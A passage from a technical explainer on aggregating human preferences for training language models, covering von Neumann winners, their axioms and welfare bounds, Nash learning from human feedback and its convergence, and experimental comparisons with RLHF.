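Response b's score exceeds a's by 0.4C − 0.1(A + B), so b scores higher exactly when versions of c make up more than a fifth of the set. With one version of each response, c's share is a third and b comes first. Adding three paraphrases of b reduces c's share to a sixth, which puts a first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, define a requirement that rules this out. A near-duplicate added to the comparison set should get almost the same reward as the original, and the rewards of the existing responses should barely change. The standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet this requirement.

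The proposed solution gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. It treats responses as points in a space and weights each one by the probability that it is the nearest response to a randomly drawn point. Near-duplicates therefore share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. With a small penalty on large scores, this method meets the standard, provided that preference shares change gradually as responses change.

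The method relies on a measure of distance that reflects what annotators care about. Adding the word "not" to a medical instruction might reverse its meaning but barely change its position in the space. Stability also doesn't make the rewards follow the majority. If a, b and c each account for a third of the space, c's weight stays near a third no matter how many paraphrases of b the model writes. But b still has the highest reward, even though most annotators prefer a.

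Majority labels give the right winner here without any weighting, because a beats every version of b and c. They are less reliable when there is a cycle. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each response has one win. Adding a paraphrase of b gives a second win to a but not to c, so a moves ahead of c.

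## What is a von Neumann winner, and what does it give up?

A von Neumann winner gives each response a probability instead of a score. With these probabilities, no other mix of responses beats it on average, even when majority preferences form a cycle.

Suppose 60% of a population prefers response a to b, 70% prefers b to c and 55% prefers c to a. (These figures arise if 35% rank the responses abc, 30% bca and 20% cab, and 5% hold each of the other three rankings.) The majority margins are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1.

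| Margin of | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| b | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

This table can serve as the payoffs of a game. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first player wins the margin of their response over the second player's. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. A player who always chose a would lose to an opponent who always chose c, and the other two fixed choices have the same weakness. A player can avoid it by choosing at random, with probabilities of 4/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 2/7 for c. The average payoffs of this mix are

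against a: 1/7 × (−0.2) + 2/7 × 0.1 = 0

against b: 4/7 × 0.2 + 2/7 × (−0.4) = 0

against c: 4/7 × (−0.1) + 1/7 × 0.4 = 0.

The mix ties with every response, so it also ties with every mix of them.

In any cycle of three, each response's probability in the von Neumann winner is proportional to the margin between the other two. Response a gets the most here because b beats c by the largest margin. That margin is four times the one by which a loses to c, so four parts of a and one part of b break even against c. Ordinary RLHF would instead score b highest, although b has the smallest share of the von Neumann winner. This is because the fitted reward model would rank responses by their Borda totals, which are 1.05 for a, 1.10 for b and 0.85 for c.

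### Why one always exists

Let M(i, j) be the margin of response i over response j. The average margin of a mix p over a mix q is

Σ p(i) · q(j) · M(i, j),

summed over all pairs. A von Neumann winner is a mix p for which this sum is never negative, whatever q is.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value, v (the minimax theorem). The first player has a random mix of choices that wins at least v on average against anything the second player does, and the second player has a mix that never loses more than v on average.

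The game of margins is also symmetric, because M(j, i) = −M(i, j), so a mix guarantees the same expected payoff whichever player uses it. If v were positive, both players could guarantee a positive expected payoff by using the first player's mix, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. If v were negative, the same would be true of the second player's mix. The value v is therefore zero, and the first player's mix is a von Neumann winner.

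Nothing in this argument depends on what the annotators prefer. It would work even if each annotator had cyclic preferences. For a short list of responses, a computer can find the mix quickly by linear programming. (A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so developers have to approach the mix by training.)

If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner consists of that response alone. Any mix that includes another response would lose to the Condorcet winner, which beats every other response and ties with itself. This holds even if the other responses form a cycle.

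Liu and colleagues point out that when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the mix must contain at least three responses. A single response would always lose to some other response. A mix of two would lose to whichever of them a majority prefers, because that response ties with itself and beats the other.

### One idea, several names

Germain Kreweras proposed an early version of this rule in 1965. Brandl and Brandt (2026) write in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that his version counted only which response wins each pair, not the size of the majority. It would give a, b and c a third each in the example above. Peter Fishburn developed the version with margins in 1984, which he called maximal lotteries. Three groups of researchers independently rediscovered Kreweras's version in the 1990s, and in 2010 Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen proposed what they called the game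 theory method for elections.

The name "von Neumann winner" comes from machine learning. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues studied systems that learn which action to take in each situation when the only feedback is which of two actions was better. Earlier work had usually aimed for a Condorcet winner, which may not exist. They aimed instead for a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy.

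### What happens to Arrow's conditions?

The von Neumann winner is defined for every preference profile, so it needs no domain restriction. However, it gives probabilities, which can't be read as a ranking. In the example, c has twice the probability of b, although 70% of people prefer b to c.

Arrow asked for a ranking, whereas a von Neumann winner is a mix of responses. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) connects the two more closely by applying Arrow's conditions to mixes. In its framework, each person has preferences over all possible mixes, and the rule must combine these preferences into group preferences over mixes. The paper keeps unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it strengthens the ban on dictators to anonymity, which requires the rule to treat everyone equally.

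They drop transitivity and instead require continuity (a small change to a mix doesn't reverse a strict preference), convexity (if two mixes are both better than a third, so is any blend of the two) and a technical symmetry condition. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that continuity and convexity guarantee a best mix, even if the preferences contain cycles.

Brandl and Brandt prove two theorems, both of which assume that people may rank the responses in any way. With at least four responses, the conditions are compatible only if each person prefers a mix p to a mix q when they are more likely to prefer a random draw from p to a random draw from q than the reverse. With at least five responses, only one rule then meets all the conditions. It prefers p to q when the average margin of p over q is positive, so its best mix is the von Neumann winner.

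Independence rules out other ways of comparing mixes. Suppose two annotators assign utilities to responses, and the group prefers the response with the higher total.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |

The group prefers a to b. If annotator 1's utility for b rises to 1/2, the total for b becomes 3/2 and the group prefers b. But annotator 1 still prefers a to b and, between two mixes of a and b, still prefers the one with more a. The change affects only annotator 1's comparisons that involve c, and independence requires that these not affect how the group ranks a and b.

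If everyone maximises expected utility, the conditions can be met only when each person sorts the responses into two classes, good and bad. The rule is then approval voting, which here would mean counting thumbs-up ratings.

Independence here applies to the group's preferences, not to the probabilities in the winning mix. Adding c doesn't change the group's preference for a over b, but it does change the mix. Without c, the von Neumann winner is a alone, and with c it produces a only four times as often as b. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* lists independence, "in a probabilistic sense", among the rule's advantages, but this doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of existing responses stay the same when new ones are added.

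### Do people compare mixes this way?

A user normally receives only one response, so the chance of getting a better one matters, but so does how much better or worse it is. Suppose three annotators rank four responses, from best to worst, as abdc, bcda and cadb. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and each of these three responses beats d by two votes to one. The von Neumann winner therefore chooses a, b and c with probability one third each and never chooses d.

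Suppose that each annotator values their first choice at 10, their second at 9, d at 8 and their last choice at 0, because it contains advice that would be dangerous for them. A random draw from a, b and c is worth (10 + 9 + 0)/3, or about 6.3, to each annotator, so all three would rather have d for certain. The random draw is still the von Neumann winner, and it beats d because it gives each annotator a two-thirds chance of a response they consider slightly better than d.

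If people care about such differences, the rule violates unanimity over mixes, and the theorem no longer applies to them. Borda scores would also rank d last here, since these rankings alone contain no information about the danger. But the example shows how strong the restriction is. Someone with the ranking abcd who satisfied it would be indifferent between getting c for certain and a coin toss between a and d, however bad d was.

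The restriction can also make one person's preferences cycle. Someone with the same ranking abcd would prefer c to a mix of 40% a and 60% d, that mix to one of 60% b and 40% d, and this last mix to c. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and argue that rational choice requires a best option in every set, but not a transitive ordering. The impossibility returns if preferences over mixes must be transitive.

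There is some evidence that people compare lotteries this way. Brandl and Brandt cite a large 2018 experimental study by Butler and Pogrebna that looked for cycles of this kind and found significant support for the rule. One motive could be to make regret less likely, since the rule picks the mix less likely to turn out worse than the one rejected. But chatbot users rarely see the response they didn't get, so they would seldom have reason for regret. The restriction is plausible when the responses differ in tone or length and nobody minds much which one they get, but it poorly describes users who ask about drug doses.

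### The axioms that single it out

Another argument for the von Neumann winner doesn't require people to have any particular attitude to chance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that it is the only rule satisfying two consistency conditions, given some mild background assumptions.

Population-consistency requires that if a rule chooses the same mix for two separate groups of annotators, it also chooses that mix for the two groups together. The von Neumann winner satisfies this because the margins of a combined group are a weighted average of the margins of its parts, so a mix that loses to no response in either group also loses to none in the combined group.

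Suppose a developer adds a′, a near-copy of a, and every annotator ranks the two next to each other. Composition-consistency requires that the probabilities of b and c stay the same, and that a and a′ divide a's 4/7 in the proportions the rule would choose if they were the only responses. If 60% of annotators prefer a to a′, a keeps the whole 4/7. If the annotators split evenly, any division is acceptable.

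No rule that simply names one or more winning responses can satisfy both conditions, so satisfying them requires randomness. Such a rule also cannot be population-consistent and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. H. P. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved this in 1978, and three options and nine voters are enough to produce the conflict. The von Neumann winner meets both of these requirements. Borda's rule is population-consistent but can reject a Condorcet winner, so Brandl and colleagues present their theorem as one way to settle the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

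The original proof described an electorate only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper extends the result to finite numbers of voters and checks which assumptions it needs, one of which is an infinite supply of possible options. With a finite supply, some other rules also satisfy both conditions, although they choose approximately a von Neumann winner. Brandl and Brandt also note that an odd number of voters with strict rankings always has exactly one von Neumann winner.

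### How much welfare can it lose?

Neither set of axioms takes into account how much people benefit from a response. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average benefit a training method can lose when it is given only pairwise comparisons.

They assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and that users may differ in any way. Each user compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing x over y are

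η · (utility of x − utility of y).

The number η measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. When η is 1, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time. When η is 5, this rises to 99.3%. The method has unlimited data but no access to anyone's utilities. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

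For the von Neumann winner, the distortion is exactly

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower figure when there are many responses. RLHF without its penalty for moving away from the reference model puts all its weight on the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the expression above.

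| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for the von Neumann winner | Upper limit for RLHF without its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss occurs because a user's chance of choosing a response rises steeply at first as its utility advantage grows, then levels off. Small advantages therefore win more votes per unit of utility than large ones. Suppose η = 5, and 20% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The two groups' preferences almost exactly cancel out, so every pair of responses splits the vote about 50–50. Response a has an average utility of 0.20, and the others have 0.08. But the vote shares don't distinguish a from the others, so if there are many responses,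 any method that uses only vote shares will probably miss a and lose a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

The upper bound on the von Neumann winner's distortion follows from the same curve. On average, the von Neumann winner beats or ties the response with the highest utility, so it must have some utility itself, because users rarely choose a worthless response over a valuable one. Gölz and colleagues work out how much by enclosing the curve between straight lines. At the curve's steepest point, the chance of winning rises by η/4 per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises only from one half to the chance of winning with a utility difference of 1. The upper bound is the first slope divided by the second.

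The gap widens when training includes the penalty. Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model. The corresponding version of the von Neumann winner still guarantees a distortion of about η/2, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. In their example, one popular response dominates the comparison data, but the reference model almost never produces it. The reward model learns mainly how the other responses fare against the popular one, so it can rank them in the wrong order. This requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. Whether RLHF does as badly without such a mismatch is an open question.

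These are worst-case figures, so they don't imply that the von Neumann winner is better on any given prompt. If people's choices are as noisy as η = 1 implies, neither method can lose much.

### Strength of feeling

The von Neumann winner depends only on pairwise choice rates, which don't directly measure how strongly people feel. In the Bradley–Terry setting, these rates still reflect strength of feeling to some extent, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Suppose 60% of users value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while the other 40% value b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0. If everyone always chose correctly, a would beat b by 60% to 40%. With η = 5, the first group chooses a over b only 62% of the time and the second group almost never does, so b wins 62% of all comparisons with a. The von Neumann winner is then b, which has the higher average utility, 0.94 against 0.60.

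This assumes that mistakes indicate indifference. People may also split evenly because a difference is hard to notice, as in Xing's example of limited attention, and the vote shares are then a misleading measure of utility.

More data from each person would help any method. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preference types. Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is. The von Neumann winner takes only majority margins as input, so it would have to be modified to use any of this information.

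### Different answers to the same question

When there is no Condorcet winner, two users who ask the same question may get answers that differ in substance. This is harmless if they asked for a poem, but many people would find it unacceptable for advice about whether to stop taking a medicine to depend on chance.

Brandl and colleagues concede that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They say acceptability depends on how much randomness there is and how often the group makes the decision. If coworkers use a lottery every day to choose a restaurant, good and bad luck even out. Model responses only partly resemble this case. A developer makes millions of draws, so averages are reliable for the population, but a particular user may ask an important question only once.

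The amount of randomness is limited. The rule mixes responses only when every response loses to or ties with another. In that case, a majority would prefer some other response to any fixed choice, unless that choice only ties. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with up to 30 options and several assumptions about voters, the mix contained fewer than four options on average. Random dictatorship, which picks a random voter and follows their first choice, almost always gives every option some chance.

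The mix also excludes clearly bad responses. If every annotator prefers x to y, then y gets no probability, because moving y's share to x would make a mix that beats the original. A response that loses to all the others also gets none. Language models already vary their answers when a question is repeated. A developer who wanted consistency could draw one response for each prompt and give it to everyone, although the luck of the draw would then average out only across prompts, not across users.

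RLHF may leave just as much to chance, but less visibly. *Jackpot!* points out that when a balanced cycle gives three responses equal fitted scores, random variation in training would probably put one slightly ahead, and strong optimisation would then make it the answer for everybody.

### Almost identical responses

Composition-consistency protects the rule against extra copies only if all annotators rank the copies next to each other. Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can change the mix, however close the approximation is.

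This can happen when a contest is nearly tied. Suppose a refusal beats a helpful answer with 50.1% of the votes, so the von Neumann winner always refuses. If we add a slightly better wording of the helpful answer, and it beats both the refusal and the original answer with 50.1% of the votes, the von Neumann winner never refuses.

However, a near-copy can never make the old mix much worse. If a new response's margins are all within 0.01 of an existing response's, the old mix loses to the new response by at most 0.01, because it didn't lose to the existing one. The switch greatly changes what users see but pleases few more of them, so a developer who cares more about stability could keep the old mix and lose almost no votes. Borda scores have a more serious problem, because even exact copies can change which response comes first.

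### When the majority takes everything

If 60% of users want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the von Neumann winner gives everyone direct answers. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the von Neumann winner mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, its probabilities aren't proportional to group size. In the opening example, 40% of people like a best, 35% b and 25% c, yet the von Neumann winner produces b only 14% of the time, compared with 35% under random dictatorship.

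A small change in the population can also change the outcome abruptly. In the earlier example from Khalaf and colleagues, 80% majorities of English speakers prefer option 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3. Equally large majorities of Spanish speakers agree on the first two pairs but prefer 3 to 1. If 49% of users are English speakers, the von Neumann winner chooses options 1 and 3 with probability of about 49.5% each, and option 2 with the remaining 1%. If 51% are English speakers, it always chooses option 1, although 80% of Spanish speakers would rather have option 3.

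Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible group sizes. If the groups could be any size, the robust lottery in this example picks option 1 with probability 2/3 and option 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40% of the time in both groups, whatever the opponent. Option 1 alone wins only 20% of the time against option 3 among Spanish speakers.

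On LMArena votes grouped by the language of the prompt, the robust lottery replaced the single winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, the mix improved the win rate in the worst-served language group, with a modest loss for the best-served groups. But robust lotteries are not population-consistent, so they fail one of the two conditions that single out the von Neumann winner. A developer must also decide which groups to protect, because a minority that nobody has labelled gets no protection.

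## Does Nash learning from human feedback reach the von Neumann winner, and does it help?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards the von Neumann winner without first scoring each response. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) as an alternative to RLHF. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the game of majority margins, the players are at an equilibrium when both use a von Neumann winner.

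### From comparisons to a game

Developers first fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. They can start with a language model prompted to pick the better response, then train it further on human comparisons. Because a preference model compares responses in pairs, it can represent a Condorcet cycle, which a reward model cannot.

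Munos and colleagues also expect preference models to depend less on which responses developers compare. In the earlier example with five annotators, response b got the highest reward only because c was in the comparison set, but 60% of annotators prefer a to b with or without c. A preference model still needs data on each kind of pair, though. In the previous section's cycle, 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 55% prefer c to a. If nobody had compared a with c, a Bradley–Terry model would predict that 78% of people prefer a to c, when only 45% do, and a preference model would have to extrapolate from similar pairs.

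The next step is to define a game between two policies, π and π′. (A policy is a language model viewed as a set of probabilities for responses to each prompt.) The first player tries to maximise, and the other to minimise,

P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

Here P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The other two terms penalise each player for drifting from the reference model π₀, as in RLHF. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, because the penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in that player's own policy.

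Their algorithm for finding the equilibrium is Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. It starts each update by blending the current policy with the reference model to make an opponent, m. It then raises the probability of each response y according to how often y beats m:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−sτ) · π₀(y)^(sτ)

new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(s · P(y beats m)).

The number s is the step size, and ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

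A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to update them one by one, so Munos and colleagues use an approximation, Nash-MD-PG. It draws a prompt, a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from the blended opponent. It then adjusts the network to change the log-probability of y in proportion to

P(y beats y′) − ½ − τ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

A response that usually wins becomes more likely, unless the policy already produces it much more often than the reference model does. The policy's opponent is a blend of the policy itself and the reference model, which developers set with a weight β between 0 and 1. With β = 0, the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1, it plays against the reference model.

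### What the penalty changes

At the equilibrium of the penalised game, each response has a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π*)/τ),

where π* is the equilibrium itself. This is the RLHF solution with the response's score replaced by its win rate against the equilibrium policy. For the cycle above, with a reference model that produces the three responses equally often, the penalty has the following effect.

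| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| 0 (von Neumann winner) | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The penalty matters even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose there are only two responses, and 60% of people prefer a to b. The von Neumann winner always produces a, but the penalised equilibrium multiplies the reference model's odds of a against b by exp(0.1/τ). With τ = 0.1, the policy produces a 73% of the time if the reference model produces each response half the time. If the reference model produces a only 1% of the time, the policy produces it less than 3% of the time.

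RLHF with the same τ would move the policy much further. The scores of a and b differ by 0.41, so RLHF would multiply the odds by 58 instead of 2.7. Win rates range only from 0 to 1, while scores have no limit, so using the same τ for both methods restrains NLHF more.

### One game for each prompt

The payoff and the penalty are both averages over prompts. If a policy can choose its probabilities for each prompt freely, its choices on one prompt don't affect its payoff from another. Each prompt is therefore a separate game, and the best overall policy plays each game as well as possible. Munos and colleagues' proof for Nash-MD also works prompt by prompt. Halpern and colleagues accordingly limit the exact match between NLHF and the von Neumann winner to a fixed prompt, a finite set of responses and no penalty.

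A real network shares its parameters across prompts, which can create cycles that nobody's preferences contain. In the earlier example with three prompts, everyone agreed which model's response was best for each prompt, but the pooled results formed a Condorcet cycle. Suppose a small network has to use the same mixture of the three models' styles for all three prompts. The equilibrium of this pooled game uses each style a third of the time, so on every prompt, everyone considers two-thirds of the network's responses worse than another available response. An unrestricted policy would use the best style for each prompt.

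### Why self-play can go in circles

Both players have the same choices and the same payoffs, so one policy can play both roles. SPO (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) does this by drawing several responses from the current policy and rewarding each one for the share of the others it beats. SPPO applies a similar idea to language models. It estimates each response's win rate against the current policy and fits the next policy so that the response's log-probability rises with that rate.

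Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each by a two-thirds majority. The von Neumann winner then produces each response a third of the time. If the current policy produces *a* slightly too often, *c* wins more than half its comparisons and becomes more common. That helps *b*, and then *a* again, so the policy keeps circling the von Neumann winner without converging to it.

The policy drifts away from the even mix. With a step size of 1 and no penalty, a policy that starts near the mix takes about 65 updates to circle it once and ends up about 35% further away. The average of all the policies still converges to the von Neumann winner if the steps are small enough. But to use this average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each response. That is impractical for large networks, so researchers care whether the final policy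 converges.

A penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which can stop the drift. In this example, with a reference model that produces each response equally often, τ = 0.01 makes the policy spiral inwards, but τ = 0.001 doesn't. Nash-MD has a guarantee for the final policy if the step size shrinks at the right rate.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) use a different remedy in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. EGPO makes a tentative update, measures how often each response beats the tentative policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those measurements to make the real update. In the same example, without any penalty, each circuit brings the policy about a quarter closer to the von Neumann winner.

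Zhou and colleagues compare the guarantees of several methods. In the table, T is the number of updates, and ε is the largest margin by which any opponent could beat the policy in the game that has no penalty. The rates leave out logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policy that converges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Average | Margin of ε after about 1/ε² updates |
| ONPO | Average | Margin of ε after about 1/ε updates |
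| Nash-MD, INPO | Final | Distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks like 1/T |
| MPO | Final | Distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks exponentially |
| EGPO | Final | The same, and a margin of ε after about 1/ε updates |

INPO's guarantee assumes that the policy stays close to the reference model throughout training. Zhou and colleagues point out that this assumption is unverified. They place DNO, another 2024 method, in the same family but do not analyse its convergence.

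These rates are slower than they look. For EGPO, the proof requires a step size of at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.01, reducing the guaranteed distance by a factor of ten takes about 460,000 updates, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses. The guarantee shows that the method converges to the right solution, but a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

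### Which games stay inside the Smith set?

When there is no Condorcet winner, we can still require a policy to avoid responses outside the Smith set, which is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. If three responses form a cycle and all beat the rest, it contains those three.

When no two responses tie, a von Neumann winner gives probability only to responses in the Smith set. Every response in that set beats every response outside it, so a mix made entirely of outside responses would lose to any response inside. If a mix used both kinds, an opponent could play only the inside responses, in the same relative proportions. The opponent would tie on average with the inside part of the mix and beat the outside part, so the mix would lose.

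Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much of this depends on using preference shares as the payoff. They replaced each share t with a payoff Ψ(t), where Ψ can be almost any function, and left out the penalty. Assuming no ties, they proved that the game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t is above one half, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t is below it.

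The sizes of the majorities therefore don't matter, so a preference model can estimate a 90% majority at 51% and still lead to the right response. But it must not reverse a majority, which is hard to avoid when there are many responses. If a preference model were right about 92% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would have only a 47% chance of correctly predicting all of a Condorcet winner's contests against nine rivals.

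To guarantee that the policy stays inside the Smith set, the payoff must also treat the players symmetrically. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the exact extra condition is

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½).

Preference shares and their log-odds both satisfy this. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 55%, switching from shares to log-odds barely changes the mix, from 57%, 14% and 29% to 58%, 14% and 28%.

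In real preference models, the probability that a beats b and the probability that b beats a may not add up to one, which breaks the symmetry. Munos and colleagues assume that they do, but Shi and colleagues list the Munos model among several that don't guarantee it. Position bias can cause this, and its effects can be surprisingly bad.

Suppose that a, b and c form a cycle with 70% majorities, and each beats a fourth response, d, with 51%. The von Neumann winner uses a, b and c equally and never d. Now suppose the preference model favours the first response it is shown, giving it a 73% chance of winning when the two are equally good. If training always places the policy's own response first, the measured win rates against an even mix of a, b and c are 71.1% for each of them and 72.3% for d. The bias helps d more because it adds more to close contests than to lopsided ones, and all of d's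 contests are close. The policy with the best worst-case payoff now always produces d, even though d loses to every other response. Averaging the preference model's outputs over both orders restores the symmetry and prevents this.

The guarantees also apply only to the game without a penalty. The penalised equilibrium gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, including those outside the Smith set.

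### Can a game reproduce the size of each group?

If 51% of people prefer *a* to *b*, a von Neumann winner always produces *a*. One might instead want a policy that produces *a* 51% of the time. When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, this generalises naturally to giving each response a probability proportional to exp(score), which Shi and colleagues call preference matching.

There is a proof that no single smooth function of the pairwise preference shares can give a game whose only solution is this policy for every set of scores and every number of responses. A function can do this if it may also depend on the number of responses, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

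This is a limited obstacle because the theorem covers only games without a penalty. Suppose preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the payoff is the log-odds, τ is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. Then the penalised equilibrium and the RLHF solution are both exactly the matching policy. The uniform reference model is the unrealistic assumption, because real reference models strongly favour some responses.

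### What a training run leaves out

Even a perfect preference model and a tiny penalty wouldn't ensure that a trained network reaches the equilibrium. Nash-MD assumes one can find the exact best update each time, whereas Nash-MD-PG takes one small step towards it. The blended opponent is also approximate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it's easy to blend the probabilities of each next token, but this doesn't give the same result as blending the probabilities of whole responses. Munos and colleagues leave the study of this difference for future work.

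A policy can also learn only from the responses it samples. EGPO's theory requires pairs drawn evenly from all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues therefore sample from the current model with settings that make its output more varied. If the model never produces the response that would beat its most frequent response, training will not reveal that the most frequent one can lose.

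The experiments of Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give an idea of the scale. They trained a small model with Nash-MD-PG for 1,000 steps of 32 prompts each, or about three draws for each of the 11,826 dialogues in their dataset. That is too few to learn a separate mix for each prompt, so the network has to generalise from one prompt to another. Their penalty was τ = 0.001. Munos and colleagues' theorem says that after T exact updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most

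8 / (τ² · (T + 1)).

For 1,000 updates, this bound is about 8,000, and anything above 1 would be a poor match. The policy may have been much closer than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

None of these studies measured how far a trained language model was from the equilibrium. One way to do so would be to freeze the policy and train an opponent to beat it. If the opponent won only slightly more than half the time, the policy would be close to a von Neumann winner, unless a stronger opponent could win more often.

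### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check convergence in small games, where they can calculate the equilibrium. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, EGPO approached the equilibrium at the exponential rate the theory predicts. Nash-MD with a constant step size levelled off some distance away, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when the penalty was large. Self-play did about as well as EGPO with larger penalties but did worse with a small one (τ = 0.01), which fits the spiral example.

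For language models, the tests with built-in cycles concern the preference model and not the policy. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* represents each response by pairs of numbers instead of a single score. With one pair, we can picture each response as an arrow from the origin. The log-odds that x beats y are

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁,

which is positive if y lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from x. Three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x₁ − y₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping x and y always reverses the sign, so the model has the symmetry that Shi and colleagues require. It is also cheap to run. Ranking ten responses takes ten evaluations, whereas a model that reads two responses together needs 45, or 90 to cover both orders.

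On the four datasets of constructed cycles, the general preference model predicted 100% of held-out comparisons correctly, against 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. Scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so 63% is close to the best possible for a model that scores responses, though the paper likens the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The test shows that a network can learn cycles when the data are full of them, but not that a policy trained on such a model would learn the right mix of responses.

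### Head-to-head results on ordinary preferences

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to choose between the summaries. Pásztor and colleagues compared Nash-MD-PG with RLOO, a standard RLHF algorithm, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and preference data from HelpSteer2. They scored the results with a preference model.

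| Study | Method | Average preference over RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Self-play | 48.9% |
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG, β = 0.75 | 60.7% |

At its best, Nash-MD-PG won about 60% of comparisons in both studies. But Munos and colleagues tried six values of β, and the choice of β mattered far more than the choice between NLHF and RLHF. They say their experiments aren't meant to show that either method is better, because the methods used different learned models, which may have differed in quality.

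The studies also disagree about which β is best, probably because Pásztor and colleagues selected their settings by win rate against the untrained model, which was also the reference. With β = 0.75, the opponent during training closely resembles that model. This selection favors policies that beat the starting model, even if other opponents can easily beat them.

Zhou and colleagues compared methods for finding the equilibrium only with each other, not with RLHF. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety-related prompts and used the same preference model to train and evaluate the policies. EGPO beat the reference model in 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53–56% of the time and MPO 51–53% of the time.

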